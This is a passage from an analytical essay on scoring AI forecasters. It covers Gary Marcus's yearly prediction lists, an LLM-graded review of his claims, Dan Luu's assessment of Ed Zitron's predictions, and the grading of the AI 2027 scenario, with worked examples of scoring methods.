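| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce, probably less than 5% | Safe | Correct |

In the seventeenth item, Marcus stood by three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3. A scorer has to decide whether to count the item as one prediction or three.

Marcus's own count therefore looks about right, but his predictions were easy to get right. Nine of the seventeen said that something would "continue". The predictions about reliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors are close to being the same prediction, though merging them hardly changes his score, from 94% (sixteen of seventeen) to 93% (fourteen of fifteen). Some thresholds were also very generous. A reader of the list pointed out that replacing even 5% of workers in a single year would be massive, yet Marcus's prediction would still have counted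 as correct if nearly twice that share had lost their jobs.

Whoever assigned these labels knew how 2025 turned out, so hindsight bias may have made some correct predictions look safer than they were. Statements from the time support the two "disputed" labels. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. According to Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the head of the software company Salesforce said early in 2025 that agents were about to start a "digital labor revolution". Newport concluded that agents had fallen far short of this, and described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

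Marcus's prediction about agents is his best result on the list, because prominent people had said the opposite. But Newport makes an exception for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and Marcus later did too. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus applied that description to Claude Code, which programmers were already using in 2025. He could say that programming is one of the "very narrow use cases" he had allowed for, though that phrase fits a whole profession poorly. He also argued that Claude Code supports his case for hybrid systems, because it has 3,167 lines of conventional pattern-matching code at its centre.

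Marcus was confident about different things from the people who worried that AI was moving too fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. He found that the public, AI researchers and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone could have got sixteen of the seventeen predictions on Marcus's list right and still badly underestimated the speed of progress, because models can hallucinate, attract lawsuits and lose money while improving rapidly.

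The headline score also leaves out the eight predictions Marcus was less confident about. He had labelled them in advance, so this is not the same as hiding failures, and the labels are a rough substitute for probabilities. If "high confidence" meant about 95%, his calibration at that level was good. But some of the other eight were bolder. One was that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of major AI companies would start to fall, which they did not. Another was that some European systems would catch up with those of the United States and China. Even if he had got half of the eight right, he would have scored 20 out of 25, or 80%, on the complete list.

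### The list for 2026

Marcus's list for 2026 is shorter and riskier. He again ruled out AGI, this time through 2027, and expected domestic robots to be "all demo and very little product". He predicted that a growing backlash would make AI an issue in the midterm elections. He also thought people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble".

Marcus normally grades his lists around New Year, and he had posted no review of this one by early November 2026. The election forecast looks correct, since opposition to data centres became a campaign issue. The robots forecast is probably correct too. In September, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quoted Rodney Brooks's opinion that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. In the same post, Marcus put the number of Brundage tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero".

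The bubble forecast is more doubtful, partly because of what Marcus has written since. On 5 November 2026 he announced that the bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he added five new predictions in *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?* (Marcus, 2026). If the bubble did pop then, it probably peaked in 2026, not 2025. He had hedged by writing that valuations "may go up before they fall", and that Wall Street's loss of confidence in 2025 would in hindsight be "the beginning of the end". Those qualifications make it hard to say which peak would prove him wrong.

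His last prediction was that this list would do worse than the previous one, because the field had become more open to new ideas. The prediction is honest, but it also gives him one correct answer if the others fail.

### 2,218 claims graded by language models

A yearly list contains only what its author chose to include. In March 2026 the newsletter writer Dave Goldblatt tried to avoid this selection by going through all 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt says he extracted "every testable claim", 2,218 in all, or between four and five per post on average.

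Language models did the grading, using the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Anthropic's Claude judged each of the 2,218 claims. ChatGPT separately checked 164 broader themes against documents published by AI companies, and a final step reconciled the two. In a Hacker News thread copied by a site called frontpage, Goldblatt described the Claude verdicts as the main result and the ChatGPT verdicts as a conservative cross-check.

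Overall, the analysis found that Marcus is right more often than wrong on claims that can be checked, and that he does best when he is specific and technical. Claude rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. According to Goldblatt, both sets of verdicts were favourable to Marcus on security flaws and unfavourable on the bubble, but they differed on borderline claims.

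The models marked 57% of the claims as supported, but Marcus was not necessarily wrong about the other 43%, since some may still be undecided. For the same reason, he was not necessarily right about the 59% of bubble claims that the models did not find contradicted.

One reader thought the data showed Marcus becoming more accurate every year. Another agreed but thought he had learned to criticize language models only where everyone already agreed with him, while keeping his larger warnings too vague to refute. Rising accuracy fits either explanation. To distinguish them, someone would have to rate how widely people accepted each claim when he made it, which neither model did.

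### Objections and replies

Goldblatt disclosed that no human had verified the verdicts. A reader called latexr replied that some or all of them might therefore be worthless, and nobody could tell. Goldblatt called this fair, pointed out that the data was public and asked people to report mistakes. latexr answered that Goldblatt was asking strangers to do the checking that should have come first.

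Another reader, dvt, looked for the reasons behind individual verdicts. The dataset marked one claim, that Tesla's names for its driving software mislead customers and could cause accidents and deaths, as "supported" but gave no source. Goldblatt replied that there was real evidence, such as investigations by the US road-safety regulator, but admitted that the dataset did not show any of it: "Right now it's just 'Claude said so.'" Goldblatt described the dataset as closer to a first draft than a final verdict, good for finding patterns but poor for checking single claims.

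Readers also noticed the circularity of asking language models whether language models are unreliable, and Goldblatt could not fully answer the objection. Marcus would face a similar problem if he cited the results in his own defence, because he tells people not to trust this kind of system. It is unclear which way any bias would run. A model might be too lenient towards the technology, or it might have absorbed the usual criticisms from its training data and rate similar claims as correct. The agreement between Claude and ChatGPT is only modestly reassuring, because they were trained on much of the same text. But when five leading models checked the same 1,000 real-world claims, they were unanimous on only about a third.

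Many of the claims are remarks, opinions or descriptions of the present rather than predictions. The reader cortesi went through the claims marked as supported and found statements such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" and that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was not sentient. Mixing these with forecasts measures how often Marcus says true things rather than how well he predicts.

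The grading date matters most for the claims about a crash. A reader doubted that Marcus had ever predicted a crash by early 2026. If he gave no date, the right verdict in March was "open" rather than "contradicted". *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that in November the Nasdaq fell 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. By then, most of the biggest American cloud companies were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. A model grading the same 63 claims that week might well have judged them more favorably.

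It would still have been too early to call Marcus right. Croucher reads the fall as a judgement on how companies pay for AI, not on the technology, and in the same month Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. Marcus had also been warning of a bubble for years while prices rose. Marking an undated warning as open avoids unfairly counting it as a miss, but a fall years later shouldn't earn him the same credit as if he had named the month.

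### Small claims and large ones

Goldblatt's total gives every claim the same weight, so Marcus could be completely wrong about the future of the industry and keep almost the same score. Claude found 41% of the 63 bubble claims contradicted, which is about 26 claims, or just over 1% of the dataset. If all 63 had been wrong, they would still have been less than 3%.

Several readers objected to this, and Goldblatt agreed that the overall accuracy was "a distraction". One way to correct it is to give each claim a weight *w* and a score *s* (1 if correct, 0 if not):

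weighted score = Σ *ws* / Σ *w*

Suppose a commentator makes 95 small claims, of which 76 are right, and 5 large ones, of which 1 is right. With equal weights, the score is 77%. If each large claim counts as much as twenty small ones, the score falls to 49%. A scorer who picks the weights after seeing the verdicts can therefore get nearly any score.

The right weights also depend on who is using the track record. Econlib's *99 lead balloons* imagines that the economist Tyler Cowen calls 99 assets bubbles and all of them go to zero. But he had also called Bitcoin a bubble when it cost $30. *99 lead balloons* argues that someone who denied all hundred bubbles would be the better forecaster despite being right only once. An investor who put a dollar into each asset would lose $99 on the others, but at a Bitcoin price of $30,000 the remaining dollar would have become $1,000. Habryka similarly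 wrote that anyone who had taken investment advice from Marcus would have done very badly. For a hospital deciding whether to let a chatbot answer patients, share prices matter little, and the claims about hallucinations should weigh more.

Weighting the claims does not address another complaint, that Marcus uses small true claims to support a large doubtful one. One reader compared him to a preacher who starts with things nobody can deny and ends with the apocalypse. Another suggested linking the claims into chains and giving a true claim less credit when its purpose is to support a false one.

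That seems too harsh, since a true statement about hallucinations is true however its author uses it. But it can be weak evidence for a larger claim, such as that the industry is heading for a crash. Suppose hallucinations were 99% likely to continue through 2025 if a crash was coming, and 97% likely if it was not. Someone who thought a crash was 50% likely should raise that to only 50.5% after seeing hallucinations continue. Repeating the claim in 120 posts adds almost nothing, because the posts all report the same fact.

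A grader also has to identify Marcus's broad claim correctly. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus says that AGI will come, though not soon, and that it will need new ideas and hybrid systems in which language models are one tool among several. He rejects the view critics often attribute to him, that language models are a fad that will soon vanish. Persistent reasoning errors are better evidence for his claim than for a stock-market crash, because a method that keeps making the same kinds of mistake may need something added to it. That evidence weakened as the errors grew rarer, but a count of claims marked "supported" doesn't reflect the change, because a single hallucination is enough to make "hallucinations continue" true.

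## Ed Zitron and the choice of which claims to score

Goldblatt tried to include every testable claim Marcus had made, but people who score Ed Zitron have picked out far fewer claims. Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, in which he argues that generative AI is a bubble and that OpenAI cannot survive in its present form. In 2026 a Reddit user posted a list of Zitron's failed predictions. Luu then scored a wider set in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, partly because nobody could tell whether the Reddit user had picked the claims fairly.

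### How each scorer picked the claims

The Reddit user posted the list in r/accelerate, a forum for people enthusiastic about rapid AI progress, and apparently shared that enthusiasm. Luu doubts the user sought out especially bad predictions, but says some were among the more absurd-sounding ones. Either way, a list that includes only failed predictions will always have a hit rate of zero.

A Hacker News user called simianwords made a similar collection of Zitron's claims and invited readers to "see for yourself whether he has a good track record", but included only claims he got wrong. In one, from 2024, Zitron suggested that consumers were losing interest in ChatGPT. By simianwords's count, its number of active users has since grown ninefold. Such a list shows that Zitron has been badly wrong, but not how often.

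For the earlier review of futurists, Luu (2022) read whole books and generally stopped only when an author became repetitive. Zitron repeats himself so much that Luu would have had to stop after a few predictions under this rule. Luu instead asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking specifically for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to.

Luu then removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that no evidence could refute, or that were almost bound to come true. Luu also left out Zitron's false statements about the present, such as his remark in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", which spared him some misses.

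Reading the posts let Luu catch predictions that ChatGPT had misread, but not correct predictions that it had overlooked. The misreadings generally made Zitron look wrong, so ChatGPT's selection of predictions may also have been biased against him. Luu could have tested this by listing every prediction in a few dozen randomly chosen posts.

### Four claims and what happened

Google forecast that its chatbot, Gemini, would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Luu puts the actual number at 750 million.

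Google's user counts for Gemini depend on what it includes and whom it is addressing. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* reports a figure that Google gave in a court case about its dominance in search, where it had a reason to look small. The figure presumably covered only the chatbot app, not people who used Gemini through search or by talking to their phones. Later in 2025, Pichai had a reason to give a large number when he announced Google's results, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes him as saying that the app had more than 650 million monthly users. By May 2026 Google was claiming 900 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The app alone passed 500 million before the deadline, so Zitron was wrong.

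The second claim is about OpenAI's revenue. In October 2024, Zitron's *OpenAI Is A Bad Business* discussed the company's forecast that it would make $11.6 billion in 2025 and $100 billion by 2029. He called the forecast so "egregious" that he was surprised it wasn't a financial crime to say it out loud. In August 2026, Zitron himself reported that OpenAI had made $13.07 billion in 2025, about 13% more than forecast. A careful scorer would mark him wrong about 2025 but wait to score the rest of his remark, because the 2029 forecast is still open.

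Zitron also wrote that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no realistic buyer. It sold for $60 billion. Luu reads Zitron's claim as implying that Cursor would not sell for even $10 billion, but the claim was wrong even without that inference, because Cursor found a buyer.

The fourth claim comes from a November 2024 talk in which Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft, and operating profit rose by at least 15% at all three. Zitron's evidence against Meta included an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, but Meta's own figures generally showed more people using its products.

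"Dying" has no deadline, so a defender could reply, as Luu acknowledges, that Meta just hasn't died yet. Under Luu's own rule against unfalsifiable claims, "dying" probably shouldn't count by itself. But the claim that these companies had run out of ways to grow was about 2024, and their results contradict it.

### "Collapse or raise more money"

The Reddit user also listed a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original post and found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise a lot more money, but the Reddit user scored only the part about collapse, which looks like a miss because OpenAI still exists. Luu thinks the omission could be bias or an honest mistake.

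Armstrong and colleagues warn against this error in their paper on famous AI predictions. People who want to win an argument stretch their opponent's claim and narrow their own. A scorer should instead find the most reasonable falsifiable version of the claim before checking whether it is true.

Luu dropped the prediction that OpenAI would "collapse or raise money". OpenAI's own projections had its costs exceeding its revenue, so it would have to find money or close. Luu thinks anyone could have predicted that much with at least 99.9% confidence. Armstrong and colleagues require a prediction to change what a believer expects to see, which supports Luu's decision. Someone who believed this prediction would have expected much the same as someone who had never heard it.

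Zitron has also made more specific versions of the argument. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), he wrote that to last more than two years, OpenAI would have to raise more money than any start-up in history and keep doing so. It would also need breakthroughs that cut its costs and gave its models entirely new uses. He said he was not claiming that OpenAI would "for sure collapse". He expected one more huge funding round but thought several were "very, very unlikely".

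Those words make the prediction much less empty. If someone is sure that a company will collapse unless it keeps raising money, and gives it a 5% chance of raising the money, they must think collapse is about 95% likely. The Reddit user left out half of what Zitron wrote but still came fairly close to what he seems to have believed, although in July Zitron spoke of "a few more years", not 24 months.

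A scorer can do better by splitting the argument into separate predictions:

- Zitron expected a record funding round. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, which he described as the largest venture-backed round ever, so this was a hit.
- That October he predicted another round at least as large by July 2025. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round at the end of March 2025 and got $10 billion of it at first, so this was also a hit. It had a date and a minimum size, so it could easily have failed.
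- He thought a series of huge rounds was very unlikely. OpenAI followed the $40 billion round with one of $122 billion in March 2026, so this was a miss.

The Reddit user's method counts Zitron's argument as one miss, and Luu's method omits it from the record. Splitting the argument into separate claims gives him two hits and a miss, but the miss matters most because his case for a collapse depended on it.

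### Is it fair to drop near-certain claims?

Luu argues that near-certain predictions hardly affect a Brier score unless they fail. If someone gives an event a 99.9% chance and it happens, the prediction adds only 0.001², or 0.000001, to the total squared error. But the Brier score is the average squared error, so a large number of easy predictions can lower it and hide poor results on the hard ones.

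Suppose a commentator makes ten bold predictions at 95% confidence and all ten fail. Their average Brier score is 0.90. The commentator then adds ninety near-certain predictions, all correct. The average drops to 0.09 and the hit rate rises from 0% to 90%, but the commentator's bold predictions are no more trustworthy. Luu makes the same point about near-tautologies, which a commentator can produce without limit.

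So there is a good case for dropping such claims, as long as the scorer drops them for everyone. The rule would remove almost everything on Marcus's high-confidence list for 2025 except his predictions about AGI and agents. It would also remove an enthusiast's prediction that next year's models will be better than this year's.

Scorers usually know the outcome when they decide which predictions were near-certain. Hindsight bias may then lead them to drop hits that were not obvious at the time, while predictions that seemed near-certain and failed stay on the list as spectacular mistakes. For example, it was nearly certain in 2024 that OpenAI would need more money, but not that investors would supply over $100 billion in a single round. In July 2024, Zitron noted that the largest funding round of the previous decade had been $14 billion.

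One solution is to keep the easy claims and compare the forecaster with a baseline. If *p* is the forecaster's probability, *b* is the probability an informed person would have given at the time and *x* is the outcome (1 or 0), then

lead over the baseline = Σ [(*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)²]

When the commentator and an informed person would both have given 99.9%, the difference is zero, so easy claims add nothing. If an informed person would have given each of the ten bold predictions 30%, the commentator's lead is about −8.1 with or without the other ninety claims. The scorer no longer has to decide which claims to delete, but still has to estimate *b*, preferably from something written before the outcome.

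Claims that nothing can refute are harder to score. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* quotes Zitron telling Vanity Fair that large language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry "when you remove all of the insane financialization". By his own account in August 2026, the latest monthly sales of Anthropic and OpenAI alone, when annualized, came to roughly $100 billion. He distrusts such annualized figures, but even if they were right, he could still attribute the excess to financialization, because he gave no way to work out how much to remove.

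Luu found that most of Zitron's predictions after November 2025 either could not fail or had not come due. Zitron had written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu suspects that he was reacting to his earlier misses. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who stops giving dates will have fewer predictions scored as misses, so a scorer shouldn't treat the drop as evidence of better judgement.

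### Luu's standpoint and tone

Luu claims to have no strong position for or against AI progress, and no financial interest in it beyond index funds and some startup investments. The 2022 review supports this, since it criticized people who had expected too much of technology just as harshly.

The tone of the Zitron review is far from neutral. Luu repeatedly calls Zitron's arguments "nonsense", suggests that his anger is an act, and compares him to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who kept wrongly predicting mass starvation for fifty years. Luu stopped watching the 2024 talk after 90 seconds on the first attempt. Luu admits to getting sloppy after reading a lot of bad reasoning, and says that a team of people rating the predictions independently would do the job better.

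The review contains mistakes. Luu writes that Kurzweil was only 7% accurate on "the exact predictions he allegedly got 86% right", but the two figures come from different lists. Luu also corrected the Zitron review after a reader pointed out that one prediction was probably about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. Luu blamed the mistake partly on Zitron's imprecise writing.

Luu also infers probabilities from Zitron's insults, and would put some of his claims at 99.9999% or higher. Zitron gave no numbers, and he may simply have been angry when he wrote that someone should have been fired. But a failed prediction scores badly even at a much lower probability. Its Brier score is 1.00 at 99.9999% and 0.64 at 80%, both much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets for saying 50%.

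None of this changes the verdicts on Gemini or OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which anyone can check against reported figures. It casts more doubt on Luu's broader conclusion that Zitron is "wrong on roughly everything", which is hard to reconcile with Zitron's two correct forecasts about OpenAI's funding.

### Zitron's account of his record

In August 2026 Zitron wrote of OpenAI that he "might have underestimated its staying power", but that his larger thesis had not changed. He called it "foolhardy to say when OpenAI might collapse", and added, "don't I know it!" According to Pixel Envy, when Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions, he replied that he had learned a lot in two years. He admits errors of timing, as Hinton did about radiologists, but unlike Hinton he does not imply a new date.

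Zitron did say what would prove him wrong. OpenAI would have to reach its projected revenue of $284 billion in 2030 and meet more than $800 billion in obligations, mostly for computing power. These numbers make his thesis easier to test, but he allows for only two outcomes, that OpenAI becomes the most successful company of all time or that it runs out of money "at some point". OpenAI could also miss both targets, renegotiate its contracts and carry on as a smaller company, and his test would not count that against him.

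His financial argument deserves more credit than a count of his failed predictions suggests. He warned in 2024 that OpenAI's costs would rise with its revenue, and by his figures they have. The company was on course to lose about $5 billion that year and lost $20.9 billion in 2025. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. In July 2024 he guessed that OpenAI would need $20 billion over the next two years to survive. The guess was far too low, but he was right that the company would need extraordinary sums.

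He can also be generous when he grades himself. In July 2024 OpenAI was working on a model called Strawberry that was supposed to reason, and Zitron thought success was "very, very unlikely". OpenAI released the model as o1 that September. In *The Subprime AI Crisis*, Zitron called it "a big, stupid magic trick" and reminded readers that he had predicted one. He had some evidence, since o1 told him that 37 American states have the letter A in their names, when 36 do. But the leading models of 2026 grew out of this approach and reason far better, so his July forecast was wrong, and so was his claim in the September post that large language models had "effectively plateaued".

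A dispute about profit margins shows how a change of definition can protect a claim. Zitron had repeatedly said that OpenAI lost money on its typical customer. The newsletter Obsolete argued that financial data refuted this, and that he then seemed to switch to saying that the margin should include the cost of training models. The difference matters because a company whose customers pay more than it costs to serve them can grow until they cover its training costs, while a company that loses money on each customer loses more as it grows. OpenAI can be deeply unprofitable in either case, so its overall losses don't settle which claim was right.

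Some of Zitron's readers see little point in scoring his predictions. One replied to simianwords that nobody can time the end of a bubble, so what matters is Zitron's data and analysis, not his predictions. That is a fair reason to read him for his accounts of OpenAI's finances, but people who accept it can't also cite him as an authority on what will happen next.

### Comparing sceptics with optimists

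Other people collect the failures of optimists. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 failed predictions made by 29 well-known people between 1950 and 2025. It includes only predictions whose deadlines had passed by 28 August 2026. A prediction that AI would never do a certain thing has no deadline, so it can't be on the list, however wrong it was. A reader who compared this list with the Reddit user's would see both sides being wrong every time.

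A scorer can also choose only from published claims, and the people who publish them are not typical of everyone with an informed opinion. Luu quotes the programmer Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". Tetlock thought much the same about media guests.

Even a modest difference in who speaks up can make opinion look more extreme than it is. Suppose that among 100 informed people, 20 expect a breakthrough within five years, 20 think it will never happen and 60 are unsure. Half of those with strong views publish them, but only a tenth of the unsure do. Readers then see 20 strong opinions and 6 unsure ones, so 77% of the published opinions are at one extreme or the other. A survey that everyone answered would put the share at 40%.

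The same caution applies to Armstrong and Sotala's archive of published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and colleagues report that the predicted dates varied widely, did not converge over time and showed no visible difference between experts and non-experts. This is good evidence against trusting a date just because an expert published it, but weaker evidence about what experts as a group believed, because those who thought the date was unknowable had no date to publish.

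The result also depends on the period a scorer chooses. Armstrong and colleagues examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, in which leading researchers expected rapid progress, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's later criticism of the field. They judged that the Dartmouth forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available but was wildly inaccurate, and that Dreyfus, an outsider, was very prescient. A scorer working in 1980 would have put the sceptic well ahead, but someone now scoring claims from 2022 to 2024 about what language models could never do would put the optimists ahead.

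### How deadlines tilt the score

The scoring date can favour one side even when every verdict is correct. For example, ten optimists and ten sceptics might have made predictions in 2023 about an event that happens in 2028.

| Prediction | People making it | Graded in 2026 | Graded in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will happen by 2025 | 4 optimists | Wrong | Wrong |
| It will happen by 2030 | 6 optimists | Open | Right |
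| It will not happen by 2025 | 3 sceptics | Right | Right |
| It will never happen | 7 sceptics | Open | Wrong |

A scorer in 2026 who counts only resolved predictions finds that the optimists got none out of four right and the sceptics three out of three. In 2029 the optimists have six right out of ten and the sceptics three out of ten, though nobody has changed a prediction or a verdict. The sceptics led in 2026 because the predictions they got wrong could not yet fail and the ones the optimists got right had not yet come true.

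The scorer could make the tilt worse by marking predictions of "never" as correct until they are disproved. The sceptics would then score ten out of ten in 2026 and lose seven of those points three years later.

If the event didn't happen at all, the optimists would have scored none out of ten by 2031, but the seven sceptics who said "never" still couldn't be marked right. A claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong but not right, and the reverse is true of a claim that it will happen one day. Luu excluded an example of each from Zitron's score: his view that progress towards AGI would never come, and an undated forecast that a company would have to add subscriptions.

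A fairer comparison would include only people who answered the same question for the same date. Predictions of "by 2025" and "not by 2025" have the same deadline, so neither side gains from the choice of grading date.

Zitron has made both kinds of open-ended claim. He said that language models could not get much better, which any new model could disprove, and new models did. He also says that OpenAI will run out of money at some point, a claim that stays open however long the company survives. If OpenAI failed in 2028, that claim would become a hit, but the Reddit user's version would still be a miss because it set a limit of 24 months.

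## AI 2027 and Situational Awareness: grading long scenarios

People who score Marcus or Zitron have to search old posts for predictions. Scenarios are easier to search because they present their predictions in order, with dates. But later events in a scenario depend on earlier ones, so one early mistake can delay everything after it. A scorer has to decide how many separate predictions the scenario contains and how to grade an event that happens late.

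Two scenarios have been graded repeatedly. In AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, argues that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

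### A pace instead of a hit rate

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 in February 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they did not mark the numerical predictions as hits or misses. They gave each one a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress kept to the scenario's schedule, 2 if it went twice as fast and 0.5 if it went half as fast. In simplified form:

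pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time the change really took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario has valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI had reached that figure by October. The increase took two or three months in the scenario and about six in reality, so the real pace was between a third and a half of the scenario's.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the pace of events both to judge their forecast and to correct it. If events follow the scenario but take longer, the two forecasters lengthen the rest of the schedule to match.

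OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule. Progress was surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software bugs. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected the top score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

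AI Futures Project also graded "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to AI software research, as behind schedule, mostly because it had lowered its estimate for the start of 2025. After AI 2027 came out, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. AI Futures Project's new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. It told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh, because uplift had grown during the year. That is a reasonable point about the speed of progress, but the scenario was still wrong about the level of uplift in 2025.

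### Fifteen predictions or a few categories

To combine the multipliers, Kokotajlo and Lifland grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. This gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, depending on how they averaged, and they settled on roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The figures differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. If those seven averaged 1, the other eight would have to average 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not want nearly half the score to depend on computing power, because most of their uncertainty is about how capable the models built with it will be, and they can track capability directly.

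Averaging by category makes sense because seven predictions about computing power are not seven independent tests, just as Kurzweil's one mistake about virtual contact should not have counted five times. But a category with one prediction then counts as much as a category with seven, and someone has to decide how to group the predictions. In this case the choice lowered the forecasters' own score, and they published the higher figures next to it.

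The choice matters because they use the pace to revise the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027, from about 21 to about 33 months after publication. They divide both figures by the pace to get the new dates.

| Average used | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
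| Mean of 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 grades can therefore move the start of the range by seven months and the end by almost a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland published the first row's dates as late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030 because they expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly than before.

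### Two grades for one prediction

METR also measures how long a programming task AI can handle. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. AI Futures Project graded this item against two forecasts. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory that came from the model behind the scenario and had AI overtaking the best programmers in March 2027. It was 0.66 times as fast as in the curve on the group's first published graph, which contained an error.

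The grade should be 0.66 under Armstrong's rule that a prediction is an act of communication, because anyone who read AI 2027 in 2025 saw the faulty curve. The 1.04 is more useful for judging whether the underlying model was sound, since a mistake in a graph is not evidence about AI. But it requires more trust, because it depends on which trajectory the authors consider central and on an adjustment for a newer version of METR's tests. If this item alone made up one of five equally weighted categories, switching grades would change the overall pace by almost eight points.

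Anyone who grades the forecasts for the end of 2026 will face the same difficulty. The original model's trajectory reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then, while the trajectory the group drew by hand for its newer model reaches about a year. A reader asked which of the two was the prediction.

### Grading the story

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought most of the scenario's descriptive passages had held up. AI 2027 predicted, for instance, that companies would advertise assistants that could order a burrito but that few people would use them. It was wrong to give OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months, since the top American companies were within about two months of each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland also admitted that a long passage on how companies train models was already true when they published it, which made it an easy prediction.

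Readers thought some of the grades were too generous. Several passages describe Agent-1, the model that OpenBrain finishes in late 2025. One reader worked out from the group's own graph that Agent-1 needed an 80% time horizon of between 40 and 167 hours. No real model had reached that, so the reader asked how the statements about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. The passages may describe the real models of 2025 well, but those models were weaker than Agent-1, and the later chapters depend on Agent-1's strength.

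Another reader objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help with biological weapons was "on track". Kokotajlo and Lifland had cited the higher risk levels that OpenAI and Anthropic assigned to their models. But Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing the higher level, so its assignment was a precaution, not a finding that the model was dangerous.

### The August regrade

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead graded the scenario again on 16 August 2026. This time AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast.

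Part of the change comes from a different list of predictions. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It also left out the computing power of China's largest AI company for lack of data, and it split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models. Dropping the old predictions removed the poor SWE-bench result but also computing items that had mostly been on schedule, so the net effect is not obvious. A scorer would have to apply the February method to the August data to find out how much AI progress itself had sped up.

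Revenue did speed up. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. Anthropic's revenue was already running at $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

The largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. The survey the group had chosen as its measure showed no rise, although the group had the impression that people were paying much more attention than a year earlier. The group wondered whether it should have picked a different measure. A reader replied that this impression came from the kind of people the group heard from, and that the survey was more trustworthy. The group conceded that outsiders should trust the one measure it had committed to over its impressions.

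The group also considered whether public attention belonged in the average, since attention does not change how fast AI advances. The argument is sound, but it came up after the bad result, and leaving the item out would have raised the pace.

The group was pleased with the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", but thought the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. As far as the group knew, China had not consolidated its AI projects or prioritized acquiring computing power. A pace multiplier handles this kind of failure badly because it measures how quickly predicted events happen, and these may never happen.

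The scenario also puts the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's. The group judged this "basically right" in two versions of its post, one citing a measured gap of about seven months and the other a gap of about four.

### What outsiders found

 A consultant in Hamburg who works on companies' use of AI built a public tracker of the scenario, partly because non-technical peers had dismissed it. The tracker splits AI 2027 into 53 predictions and gives each a status. AI agents gather the evidence, and the builder approves every change. These were the results about a year after publication:

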